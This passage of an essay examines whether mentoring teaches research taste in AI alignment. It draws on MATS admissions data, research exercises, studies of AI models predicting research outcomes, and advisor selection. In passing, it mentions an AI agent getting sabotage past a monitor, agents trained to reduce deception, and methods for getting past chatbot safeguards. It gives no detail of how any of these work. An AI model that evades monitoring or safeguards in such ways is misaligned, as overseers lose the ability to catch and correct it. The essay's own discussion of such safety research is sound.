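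Applications don't predict the ratings well either. According to MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application information explained 8% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in one program, 34% in the next and 26% in the one after that. The last two figures contradict the commentary, which puts the figure below 25% in every program. Each calculation used only 55 to 67 people. Scores on a coding test helped applicants get in but had almost no relationship to mentors' later ratings.

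Some of the unexplained variation could come from what mentees learn in the program, but some must come from projects that go badly, mentors who don't suit their mentees, and the imprecision of a score out of ten. MATS had also already removed the weakest applicants, which makes any prediction look worse among those who remain. The unexplained variation therefore doesn't show that what happens in the program matters more than who gets in.

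### The research taste test

MATS set the research taste test for its summer 2026 applicants in a fictional scenario about nanobots. MATS's *D4 — Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a correlation of 0.64 between the test's two parts and suggests that one part might be enough. The correlation is also reassuring, because the two parts would not agree so well if the test measured nothing.

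The scores modestly predicted whom mentors would rank. In the MATS analysis, a randomly chosen applicant whom at least one stream ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance (this figure is the AUC; 95% interval 57% to 69%). Streams ranked 47% of the applicants in the top group, 28% of those who met expectations, 21% of those who came close and 12% of those who fell below.

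Mentors may have ranked people partly because of their scores. Graders flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI tools. These applicants averaged 64, matching the top group, yet streams ranked only three of them. The analysis attributes this to mentors disregarding high scores when they saw evidence of cheating, which implies that mentors could see the results. If so, the scores and rankings agree partly because mentors used the scores, so they are not fully independent judgments of the same person.

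A more basic problem is that mentors' rankings are opinions about applicants, formed before the applicants have done any research in the program. The summer 2026 analysis was finished in May, so it has no later ratings or projects to compare with the scores. The test also gives every applicant the same research direction. Deciding how to evaluate it and what to do next takes taste, but applicants never have to find a direction worth evaluating.

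The test does make Wentworth's argument a little more relevant to MATS. Taste scores were almost unrelated to the composite rating, so choosing people who do well on both could quickly run out of applicants. Of the 393 applicants, 55 (14%) reached the top group on taste. If 14% of the pool also had an equally high composite rating and the two measures were unrelated, only about 2%, or eight people, would be high on both.

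The unsigned pages deserve some caution because their commentary contradicts their own tables in at least three places. According to the commentary, for example, the applicants whom mentors ranked did visibly better on a separate policy writing test, but the average scores were identical. The numbers are therefore more useful than the conclusions, and the conclusions about taste are based on a single round of applications. A useful check would be whether high scorers from summer 2026 choose better problems in the extension, when their mentors are guiding them less.

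### An experiment to separate the two

Comparing MATS with a less selective program would not settle the question. SPAR, for example, is a remote, part-time program without stipends that accepted about 300 people in one round, roughly three times as many as MATS. Kidd would bet that SPAR participants go on to do much less valuable research on average, but acknowledges there may be many confounders. MATS gives participants more money, more time and an office, and the participants themselves differ.

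A lottery would be better. Mentors could choose most of their mentees as usual, but for the last place or two they would name twice as many acceptable candidates as places and choose among them at random. The winners and losers would then be equally good on average at the start. Wentworth had similarly planned to pick his apprentice at random from a pool of qualified applicants.

Everyone in the lottery would read 40 short project proposals before the program and say which ones deserved six months of work. They would judge new sets of proposals at the end of the program and again a year later. Some of the proposals should describe projects that other researchers had already finished but not yet published, so their results could help show which choices were good. Experienced researchers who had never worked with the mentors would judge the other proposals, without knowing who had won the lottery.

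If MATS only selects for taste, admitted and rejected applicants should improve equally. If it teaches taste, admitted applicants should improve more and still be ahead a year later. Comparing mentees' choices with those of their own mentors would also be useful. A mentee who came to agree with their mentor, but did no better on finished projects or with outside judges, would have picked up that mentor's opinions rather than better taste.

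Such a result would still not show that the winners learned from their mentors, because they would also get peers, seminars and a research manager. A third group could get all of these without a mentor. If they improved nearly as much as the people with mentors, that would support Lave's account and count against the strong version of the apprenticeship claim. If they hardly improved, that would be much stronger evidence for close supervision than the existing surveys provide.

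If mentoring improved taste by 0.37 standard deviations, the average benefit of tutoring in randomised studies, the experiment would need about 115 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Adjusting for the first set of judgments would reduce this to about 68 per group if early and late scores had a correlation of 0.64, like the two parts of MATS's test. MATS now runs three programs a year, so a lottery for 20 places in each would provide 60 winners and 60 losers annually. Recruiting enough people would take a little over a year of admissions, and seeing whether any difference lasted would take another year.

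Nanda could run a smaller version of the same experiment in his exploration phase. Everyone in it gets the same five weeks of teaching. He must already find it hard to decide between the people near the cut-off, so he would lose little by choosing among them at random. But with about 32 people in each round, it could take many years to detect an effect unless it was very large.

As a much easier first step, MATS could give a new version of its taste test to the summer 2026 mentees and to applicants who narrowly missed a place. This would be less convincing than a lottery, because mentors may have chosen people for qualities the test did not measure. Even a lottery would only show what mentoring does for people near the cut-off, because mentors would still pick their favourites, who might learn more from a mentor than others would, or might need one less.

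## How far writing, exercises and AI models can replace a mentor

The fourth premise of the apprenticeship claim is that no less intensive method teaches research taste nearly as well as close supervision. Alignment researchers have tried publishing exercises, lists of advice and diaries of their own work, and since 2025 several groups have trained AI models to judge research ideas. These models also provide a test of the second premise, that writing leaves out much of this judgment. If a model is trained on papers and results without a mentor, any taste it shows must have come from those records.

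### Exercises

Chris Olah's first research taste exercise is to write down a list of ideas and have a respected mentor rate each one from 1 to 10. This is good practice, but it can't replace a mentor because it requires one. A newcomer can do the second exercise alone. People who brainstorm seriously have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, and Olah advises them to notice when someone else tries one of their untried ideas and compare the results with what they expected.

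Suppose the newcomer with three possible projects writes down 60 ideas in January and guesses how each would turn out. If other groups have published papers on eight of them by December, the newcomer can check eight guesses in an afternoon of searching, which is four times as much feedback as they would get from finishing two projects.

Those eight papers are a biased sample, because groups that tried an idea and failed have mostly published nothing. The newcomer will often discover good ideas they underrated, but rarely bad ones they overrated. The lie-detecting probe could fail in five laboratories without the newcomer hearing about it, while a mentor who knows people there probably would. Olah expects his exercises to provide far more feedback than finished projects do, but of lower quality. His evidence is modest. He thinks his own taste has improved and that the exercises have helped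 the occasional person he mentored or managed, but those people also had his guidance.

John Wentworth's published workshops show what an exercise needs to work without its author. In one, participants estimate how long each part of a program will take to run, then run it to see how wrong they were, so nobody has to mark their answers. In another, called Fast Experiment Design, they take a concept or an argument and look for quick ways to probe it. Wentworth wants a way of looking at the system that could also reveal things nobody thought to ask about, rather than an experiment that settles one yes-or-no question, which gives at most one bit of information. For example, a researcher might compute the largest singular values of a matrix in a neural network, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. These can show whether information is passing through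 a one-dimensional bottleneck, and may also show something unexpected.

That distinction is easy to repeat after one reading but harder to apply. Wentworth writes in *MATS Models* that the exercise "relied pretty heavily on me personally giving groups feedback" on how well their ideas fitted it. He concluded that he needed to make the exercise clearer, which may be possible. Participants said they valued the workshops, but he didn't know whether any of them taught lasting skills.

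One participant in a later, six-week round of the workshops found Wentworth's personal feedback less essential. In the last week, participants presented their plans and he responded in front of the group. The participant writes in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* that most of the value came from hearing Wentworth say interesting things, which people could also get by reading his posts. This testimony directly contradicts the fourth premise, but the participant also thought the session would have been more useful with a more concrete plan to discuss.

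In his reply to this account, Wentworth describes two kinds of problem. Several participants had got stuck on an exercise analysing a small image classifier. He pointed them to two linear algebra lectures he had since recorded, so the next group could get that help without him. He also thought he had run one workshop badly. Participants were supposed to turn an intuition into a mathematical conjecture, but many made a concept precise without claiming anything about it. He had run the workshop before with people selected differently, who had needed different help. He wrote down the missing advice only after somebody noticed what this group was getting wrong.

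Other exercises give even less practice in choosing problems. *Alignment research exercises* contains a few dozen questions, such as how else one might test whether a neural network is planning ahead. Readers can learn a lot about alignment from these, but someone else has already decided what is worth asking. The introduction advises them to keep considering whether each exercise is useful, and why. Answering that takes taste, and readers have no answer key to check their judgment against. A commenter describes trying to clarify the field's concepts alone as "slow and feedback-impoverished".

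### Rules of thumb

Experienced researchers also offer rules for choosing projects. Olah reproduces one from Rachel Prudden, who suggests imagining that another group wrote the planned paper and asking whether it would be exciting to read. The rule works well on the flattery test, which it would reject because hardly anyone would be excited to read about another such test.

The rule doesn't settle whether to go ahead with the probe, because the answer depends on which paper the newcomer imagines. A paper describing a reliable lie detector would be very exciting, but the mentor's objection is that the probe won't work. To apply the rule properly, the newcomer would need to imagine the paper they are likely to end up with, about a probe that recognises topics, and doing that takes the judgment the rule was meant to replace.

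Good rules can also conflict. Boaz Barak, whom Olah also quotes, looks for problems that isolate the main obstacle in a field, even if the result won't sound impressive. A paper on such a problem might easily fail Prudden's test. Both rules seem sensible, and neither includes guidance on choosing between them.

AI models have had similar trouble with written guidance. Baig and colleagues gave models the rubric that human researchers had used to score safety proposals, examples of those researchers' preferences, or both. Most models did better with some of this help than with none, but examples helped only some models. Models given examples often relied on shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. A mentee who reads a mentor's last ten verdicts could make the same mistake.

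### Diaries and recordings

A research journal can record the false starts that a paper leaves out. LessWrong's *Research Taste* reading list includes one by Thomas Kwa and Adrià Garriga-Alonso. Shoshannah Tekofsky's *Research Journals* are weekly notes from six months of learning AI safety.

Readers can use a researcher's diary much as Neel Nanda's mentees use his answers. They stop at an entry, predict what the researcher will do next, and read on to check. Any number of people can do this without taking up more of the researcher's time. But if the researcher dropped an idea because it "didn't seem promising", readers cannot ask why. Diaries kept by learners also show how learners think, so senior researchers' diaries would be more useful for acquiring taste. However, senior researchers have less time to keep them and more reason to leave out what they think of their colleagues' projects.

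Recordings can capture things that a researcher would never think to write down. Stephen Wolfram, for example, has streamed some of his working days on YouTube, and viewers can pause at a difficult moment, replay it or skip ahead. Thousands of people can watch a stream, while a painter's workshop had room for only a few apprentices. Some writers on education therefore hope that apprenticeship can move online and serve far more people.

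Open-source software suggests that broadcasting a mentor's working day would only partly work. Anyone can read the code, study how it changed and submit an improvement, and many programmers have learned this way. But checking beginners' contributions can overwhelm the people who maintain popular projects. An online mentor would have the same difficulty, because correcting mistakes takes time for each learner, even though being watched doesn't. Recording the mentor correcting a few learners would partly solve this, since others have probably made the same mistakes. Many alignment researchers also work at companies that are unlikely to let them broadcast their day.

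### Yudkowsky and his readers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field, has probably tried harder than anyone to teach alignment in writing, and he thinks it largely failed. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he argues that reading the list cannot make someone a core alignment researcher. They would need to be able to write it themselves without prompting. After two decades, he was still writing the list himself, despite having tried hard to find people who could replace him.

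Yudkowsky's testimony is good evidence that his readers produced little he considered comparable to his own work, but this is a demanding standard. Someone who learned a great deal from him and then decided that he was wrong about the most important problems would not meet it. He had also worked in person for years with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. If none of them could have written the list either, then close contact failed too, and his testimony counts against the third premise as much as it supports the second.

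Yudkowsky's own career is evidence against the strong version of the apprenticeship claim. He is largely self-taught, and nobody could have supervised him in alignment when the field barely existed. Anyone who trusts his taste enough to accept his verdict on his readers must also accept that he acquired it without an alignment mentor.

Some later researchers also came to the field mainly through reading. Steven Byrnes, a physicist, read and blogged about alignment in his spare time before making it his full-time work, though he may have brought much of his research taste from physics. People who learned to do research purely by reading are hard to find, because almost everyone has had teachers, colleagues or friends who corrected them.

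### What AI models learn from past results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict which of two research ideas would work better. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and recorded which did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and let it search earlier papers. They then tested it on 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one idea that appeared after the model's training data ended. Accuracy rose from about 52% before training to 77%.

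Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in language processing to judge 45 of the pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each on it, and the majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). The model was right on 29 (64.4%). Luck could explain a difference of seven pairs, but the experts did surprisingly badly. On average they agreed with their own group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

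*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar accuracy with a much smaller model. The researchers built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards. Their trained model picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a far larger model that they had not trained for the task.

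These experiments show that people can recover a good deal of judgment from published records. That counts against the second premise, but less than it might seem, because the models learned mainly from results and not from written rationales. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy was only 48%. GPT-4.1 had produced the training reasoning itself when it was close to guessing, so much of that reasoning was probably bad. With better explanations and further training, Mule and colleagues' model reached 71.35% while giving reasons, but it still did better when it answered without them. The physics students Thomas Kuhn described similarly learned more from solved problems than from rules.

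Both groups tested tactical taste, since the two ideas in each pair had the same goal. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing problem choice by comparing papers that could be about quite different questions. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and trained models to predict from the titles, abstracts and dates which paper had more citations. Training raised their best model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, and the model did about as well on papers from 2025, after its training period. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved in physics, from 64.4% to 70.9%, so it must have learned something more general than which topics were popular in one field.

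However, researchers write abstracts after finishing the work and usually include the result, which someone choosing a problem doesn't have. Tong and colleagues also trained a model to propose research ideas. Other AI models preferred these to an untrained version's ideas about 80% of the time, but nobody carried out the research to check whether the models' preferences were right.

### AI models and alignment research

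*Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* (2026), by Dani Roytburg and a co-author, tests tactical taste in alignment itself. They took four recent papers, hid everything except the main finding, and had seven models propose up to 64 follow-up experiments for each. Another model then checked whether any proposal matched one of the hidden experiments. Together, the models found all eight hidden experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another.

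The five the models missed in that paper all concerned inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on bad behaviour while explicitly asking for it, so that the model is less likely to behave that way when not asked. No model connected this technique to the paper's main finding, as the researchers had. Even when shown one of the inoculation results, the models only sometimes proposed the most obvious extension.

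In this test, no paper had more than 12 hidden experiments, so a model with 64 guesses could do well without knowing which ones mattered. But a model got no credit for an excellent experiment that the researchers hadn't thought of. A commenter also found that the post's claim that two models had memorised one of the papers was wrong. Roytburg accepted the correction, and both agreed that memorisation probably had not affected the results.

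When a problem already has good benchmarks, AI models may not need an experienced researcher to suggest an approach. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe teams of AI agents that looked for training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception. For seven of these failures, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and learn from each result, while the researchers could not revise their ideas.

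In a second comparison, more relevant to mentoring, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Expert guidance on where to start made no noticeable difference to how well the runs did. But humans had chosen all ten failures and the benchmarks for measuring them. Those choices mattered, because agents that optimised a single benchmark found methods that didn't carry over to other tests.

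Models do much worse at judging whole safety proposals. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs from their study in which one researcher had confidently preferred one proposal by a wide margin, then tested whether AI models could identify the favourite. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was only slightly better than chance.

| Study | What the model had to predict | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
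| Wen and colleagues | Which of two methods does better on benchmarks | 77.0% | 51.9% before training |
| Mule and colleagues | The same, using a much smaller model | 77.1% | 61.1% for GPT-5, untrained |
| Tong and colleagues | Which of two papers has more citations | 82.7% | 69.7% before training |
| Baig and colleagues | Which of two safety proposals a researcher prefers | 60% (no training for the task) | 77% for other researchers |

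The models in the last row had not been trained for the task, so their results don't show that taste is harder to learn from records in alignment than in other fields. GPT-4.1 was also close to chance on Wen and colleagues' test until it was trained on 6,000 examples. A model might do as well on safety proposals after training on thousands of them with their outcomes, but no such collection exists because alignment has no agreed way to tell which proposals succeeded. Researchers could train a model on their own preferences instead, but it would learn what they like, whether or not they are right.

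A quick answer may also understate what a model has learned. Fable 5 was right 48% of the time at its low effort setting and 60% at the maximum, where it reasoned longest. Longer reasoning didn't consistently help the four other models that Baig and colleagues tested this way. Every model except Fable 5 scored within the range that guessing could produce.

### What citations leave out

Predicting citations is useful for someone who wants an academic career, but it could mislead an alignment researcher. Suppose the newcomer's third project shows that an AI agent can get sabotage past a monitor, and one company fixes its monitor as a result. The fix could prevent a serious accident, even if the paper receives only a dozen citations. Another flattery test might receive hundreds, because researchers who use a benchmark cite it. A model trained on citations could therefore recommend the flattery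 test that the mentor rejected.

Citations may also favour some kinds of safety research over others. *Does Progress in AI Safety Require Progress in AI?* scores safety papers by how much they depend on capable AI models. The median score rises from 2 to 3 among the most cited quarter, while papers on theory and agent foundations (the basic principles of how agents reason and act) have a median of 1. A model trained on these citations might therefore learn to mark down theoretical work such as Wentworth's. Some alignment researchers would agree with that judgement and others would strongly object, and citation counts can't show who is right.

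Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first. This problem is more extreme in alignment, since some alignment research prepares for AI systems that don't exist yet.

### Asking a model instead of a mentor

A mentee might still find a model's verdicts useful, since they are cheap and available at any hour. Ideally, the model would imitate a particular mentor. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with seven researchers in quantum algorithms. Each researcher chose one proposal from each of 15 pairs, and the system then predicted their choices on ten more pairs. Its score, which gave more weight to choices the researchers felt sure about, was 69%, compared with 48% for a language model that was simply shown the 15 choices.

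Almost all of that success came from a general model of which proposals scientists prefer. This model scored 68% before the system had learned anything about the individual researcher. Fan and colleagues found two researchers who made opposite choices on the same pairs, and the version adapted to each researcher captured more of their disagreement. But with only 70 test pairs, a gain of one percentage point means very little. A convincing imitation of a mentor would probably require many more than 15 of their verdicts.

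The general-purpose models that Baig and colleagues tested are not yet good enough to rely on for judging safety proposals. Over ten choices like those in their benchmark, random guessing would get about five right, Fable 5 would get six and another researcher nearly eight. Real choices are usually harder, because the pairs in the benchmark had a clear favourite.

A mentee who asks a model to compare two proposals should ask twice, with the order reversed the second time, because swapping the order changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also overrated proposals that answered the question in the prompt. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, although they could test this on only 18 pairs. A mentee who explains at length why they want to build a lie detector may therefore get a more favourable response than the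 idea deserves. A model may also favour its own writing, so a mentee should be especially careful about asking it to rate a proposal it helped to write.

A model can do other parts of a mentor's job without having good taste. It can find earlier papers that the mentee has missed. It can also act as the partner in Wentworth's exercises, who keeps demanding concrete examples and avoids steering the conversation. Wentworth thinks almost everyone is too polite to do this properly, but a model can keep demanding examples for as long as the mentee is willing to continue.

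The collections of past results might be more useful to a mentee than any model's opinion. A person could work through Wen and colleagues' 6,000 training pairs, predicting each winner and then checking the actual result. At the experts' pace of nine minutes per pair, this would take about 23 working weeks, slightly less than the six months a newcomer might spend on one failed project. A few hundred pairs might be enough to show whether people improve. This would teach them, without a mentor, to predict which method wins on a benchmark. To practise choosing alignment problems in the same way, they would need a record of which problems turned out to matter.

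## Whether mentors pass on good judgment or their own opinions

Nobody has a record of which alignment problems turned out to matter, so mentors had none to learn from. A mentee can only learn good judgment from a mentor who has it, so the apprenticeship claim depends on its first premise, that some researchers are better than others at judging which problems matter.

In the *TASTE* study, safety researchers agreed about proposals barely more often than chance, which suggests a rough limit on how good the average researcher's judgment was. If two equally good judges each pick the better of two proposals with probability q, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of 53% then implies that q is about 62%, or lower if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. A few researchers could be much better than that. If one in ten were right 90%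 of the time and the rest were guessing, agreement would average 50%, and a newcomer would have to work out which of the ten to follow.

### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments go wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often right. They set out to write about their differences and found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) argues that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice to learn them, with quick and clear feedback.

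Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet the first. Philip Tetlock recorded experts' predictions and found, after about fifteen years, that their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein say this is because large historical developments are too complicated for anyone to predict.

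Designing alignment experiments is more like firefighting, in that people quickly find out whether their judgments were right. A researcher who trains a lie-detecting probe can test it on new topics the same afternoon. Someone who has done this a few hundred times has had many chances to learn which results are too good to be true. Some of these lessons will go out of date as AI models change, but researchers should discover that from their next few experiments.

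Researchers choosing a problem make at least three predictions: whether a method will work, whether anyone else will use it, and whether it will make a far more capable AI system safer. They find out the first within months and perhaps the second within a year or two, but they may never find out the third. A mentor could therefore have good intuitions about the first, passable ones about the second, and no useful ones about the third. Nobody knows whether today's research contains reliable clues to the safety of future systems, and if it does, nobody has yet had the feedback needed to learn them.

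Kahneman and Klein call this uneven ability fractionated expertise and think most professionals have it. An auditor may be very good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing fraud. A financial analyst may understand a company well without being able to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Both experts and the people watching them find it hard to see where the skill ends. A mentor whose advice on experiments has been right all year will probably sound just as convincing about which problem matters most.

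The mentor's confidence doesn't help distinguish good judgment from opinion either. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. A mentor could confirm a hunch about research in a similar way. If a mentor who believes in probes has five mentees work on them, a year later there may be five papers citing each other, and the area will look active. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, stress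 that people need feedback that is accurate as well as immediate. The citations would arrive fairly soon, but they would mostly reflect the mentor's recruitment of people to work on probes.

### How much accuracy survives copying

A simple model shows what a mentee gains by copying a mentor's verdicts. Suppose the mentor says yes or no to each idea and is right with probability q. The mentee gives the same answer as the mentor with probability a, and departs from it at random. The mentee is then right either by matching a correct verdict or by departing from a wrong one, so the probability of being right is

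aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

If the mentor is right 70% of the time and the mentee matches 90% of the mentor's verdicts, the mentee is right 66% of the time. If that mentee trains someone who copies equally well, the new mentee is right about 63% of the time. The formula can also be written as 0.5 + (2a − 1)(q − 0.5), so when a is 0.9, each generation keeps 80% of the previous one's advantage over guessing.

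| Mentor is right | Mentee who matches 75% of verdicts | Mentee who matches 90% | That mentee's own mentee, also matching 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 58% | 56% |
| 70% | 60% | 66% | 63% |
| 80% | 65% | 74% | 69% |

If the mentor is only guessing, even perfect copying teaches the mentee nothing about which ideas are good. If the mentor is wrong more often than right, copying more faithfully makes the mentee's judgment worse. The benefit also depends on how well the mentee would have done alone. A mentee who ends up right 66% of the time has gained a lot if they would have been right 55% of the time alone, but has lost a little if they would have reached 68%.

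The model assumes that whenever mentor and mentee disagree, the mentee has made a mistake, which can be unfair to the mentee. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from the results of a personality test. He then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments and tried it on new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on, because it applied the same approach every time, while people often judge the same case differently on different days.

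A mentee could improve on a mentor in the same way. Suppose the mentor follows a rule that is right 75% of the time but misapplies it to one idea in ten, perhaps when tired. The mentor is then right 70% of the time. A mentee who learns the rule and never misapplies it is right 75% of the time and still matches 90% of the mentor's verdicts. So if a mentor is right 70% of the time and a mentee matches 90% of the mentor's verdicts, the mentee could be right 66% or 75% of the time.

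Mentees also get evidence from their own experiments, which sometimes shows that the mentor was wrong. In older sciences, the most successful mentees usually work on some of their mentor's topics and add their own.

Having several mentors can help even more. If three mentors are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 78% of the time. But if all three learned from the same person and make the same mistakes, asking the second and third adds nothing.

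A mentee can learn how to reason as well as what to conclude. If a mentor rejects a lie-detecting probe, for example, a mentee who understands why, rather than just copying the verdict, can tell when the objection no longer applies.

### Who chooses the mentors

Shared mistakes matter more when one program trains a large part of a field. MATS had 63 mentees in winter 2023–24, when it estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers. It worried that supporting too many mentors with one style of research might unintentionally steer the field.

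That winter, 52% of the mentees' final presentations included interpretability research. Many people apply to MATS because they already want to work on interpretability, so this figure isn't evidence that mentors persuaded anyone. But the number of places in each subject depends on which mentors are chosen, and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, supervised ten of the 63 mentees. MATS concluded that interpretability had become too dominant and planned to reduce its share. It also decided to set up a board of senior advisors to help choose mentors.

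MATS described the new system in an account of its winter 2024–25 program. MATS chooses advisors, who choose mentors, who choose mentees, who often choose their own projects. It calls this a "chain of trust" because its staff cannot be experts in every kind of safety research. For that winter, it listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30 and got 12. They rated 87 prospective mentors from 1 to 10, with a median of four advisors rating each applicant. MATS accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more and some who averaged between 5 and 7.

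The new system came with a clear change in topics. MATS accepted 7 of the 24 applicants in interpretability (29%), compared with 11 of the 18 in oversight and control (61%), which covers ways of supervising AI systems and limiting the harm they can do. Mentors in interpretability got 23% of the mentees, which is probably a real fall from the earlier 52% of presentations, although the two figures aren't directly comparable. The advisors don't seem to have simply favoured their own fields, because six of the 12 worked on interpretability and six on control. There is also no way to check which share is better.

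Averaging the ratings limits the effect of one advisor's whims, but it also works against unusual agendas. An applicant whom four advisors each rate 7 gets in, while one with a 10 and three 4s averages 5.5 and normally doesn't, even though the advisor who gave the 10 may have seen something the others missed. MATS made some allowance for this by choosing among the applicants between 5 and 7 partly to increase the variety of research and partly to offset possible biases among its advisors. It also paid special attention to specialists' ratings in neglected areas.

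MATS hoped that describing the system would help funders trust it. A commenter objected that outsiders could not audit the system without the advisors' names, because they could tell very little about the advisors' judgment from knowing that some had worked at AI companies or were interested in control. MATS replied that it had promised the advisors anonymity, as many journals do with reviewers, so they could be honest without fear of reprisals. The commenter pointed out that anonymous review is fairly recent and has a mixed record at best, and suggested letting advisors choose whether to be named. MATS later gave them that choice, and 10 of the 12 agreed to be named, including Adam Gleave and Nanda.

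Knowing the advisors' names makes it easier to spot conflicts of interest. Some had applied to be mentors, and MATS says it ignored any ratings they gave themselves. But the names don't show whether the advisors choose problems well. Researchers who study expertise often rely on colleagues to identify the experts, and Kahneman and Klein accept this when there is also evidence that the colleagues' opinions reflect real success. Firefighters have seen enough fires to know when one would have spread less under a different captain. Alignment researchers have much less evidence to use when they rate each other's choice of problems.

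### A program without mentors

Adam Shimi tried to avoid the problem of inherited opinions. In 2022 he ran Refine, a program at the AI company Conjecture for people who wanted to work on alignment theory. When Conjecture introduced the program, it argued that the field needed many more approaches to alignment. Shimi wanted participants to develop "their own radically different agendas", so he looked for resourceful people with unusual ways of thinking. They got readings, exercises and feedback on their ideas, but no individual mentors.

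None of the five participants met the target. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, published that November, Shimi reports that two were pursuing their own ideas, though these were not radically different from existing approaches. A third was still developing an agenda, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment. Together the participants had written about 25 posts, and several alignment researchers thought the group had come to understand the problem deeply. All five said Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

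Shimi thought he could have come closer to the target. He had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two communities that already supplied many alignment researchers, so he was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. He also wished he had begun with a broad survey of existing work and had participants look for flaws in it. He decided not to run the program again, partly because he had come to doubt its goal. He thought that training people to find new directions leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation.

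Refine's results don't show that people need mentors to come up with new agendas. If one in 20 promising newcomers would ever start a radically new agenda, a group of five would include no such person 77% of the time. Refine also lasted only a few months.

People without assigned mentors still ended up close to established approaches. They came from similar communities and had probably read many of the same posts. Opinions can also spread through writing, so replacing mentors with reading lists might not make the field more varied. AFFINE, a later retreat that also looks for new ways of framing alignment, relies mainly on participants teaching each other, with mentors available to talk to.

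### What happens when a leading scientist dies

A senior researcher can also influence people they have never supervised. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had been working with similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived.

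After a star scientist died, former coauthors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison would predict, while non-coauthors published 8.6% more. Within five years, the extra papers made up for the missing ones. Judged by citations, they were also unusually good. Non-coauthors published 38% more papers that reached the top 1% for citations, but no more that fell in the bottom quarter.

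Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had not worked in the subfield before. They took up its central questions but drew on newer research and on papers from outside the subfield. The stars had not obviously been keeping these newcomers out, since in their last five years only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that award grants at the National Institutes of Health, and only three others had edited journals. Because the effect was larger for more eminent stars, Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge them. An earlier version of the paper concluded that stars "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long", but Azoulay and colleagues left this sentence out of the published abstract.

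This doesn't mean a field is better off without its best scientists, because Azoulay and colleagues left the star scientists' own papers out of their counts and so did not measure what the subfields lost when those papers stopped. They also warn against applying the results to sciences that are organised differently, and alignment is far smaller and younger than biomedicine.

Still, the study shows how good judgment can do some harm when everyone defers to it. A star who is right about most things may still discourage people from testing the things the star is wrong about. Leading alignment researchers often say in public which agendas they consider hopeless, so a newcomer might drop a good idea without speaking to the person who discouraged them.

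### Judgments that nobody can check

If a mentor turns down an idea and says only that it feels unpromising, neither the mentee nor a funder can tell whether this comes from long experience or from dislike of a rival's approach. This is a good argument for asking mentors to give reasons, which other people can often check. For example, if the mentor says that two groups have already half-finished the same project, the mentee can email both groups to find out whether that is true.

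One objection to requiring mentors to give reasons is that people are bad at explaining their own decisions. According to Kahneman and Klein, even skilled judges are often unaware of the clues that guide them. A mentor who has to give a reason will usually find one, but it may have nothing to do with how they reached their verdict. The requirement could also favour projects that are easy to defend over good projects that are harder to defend.

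A hospital that ignores judgments its nurses can't explain could lose useful knowledge. Some nurses in newborn intensive care units could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, but at first they couldn't tell researchers how they knew. The researchers then went through particular cases with them and found a range of clues. Some had never appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training program for new nurses.

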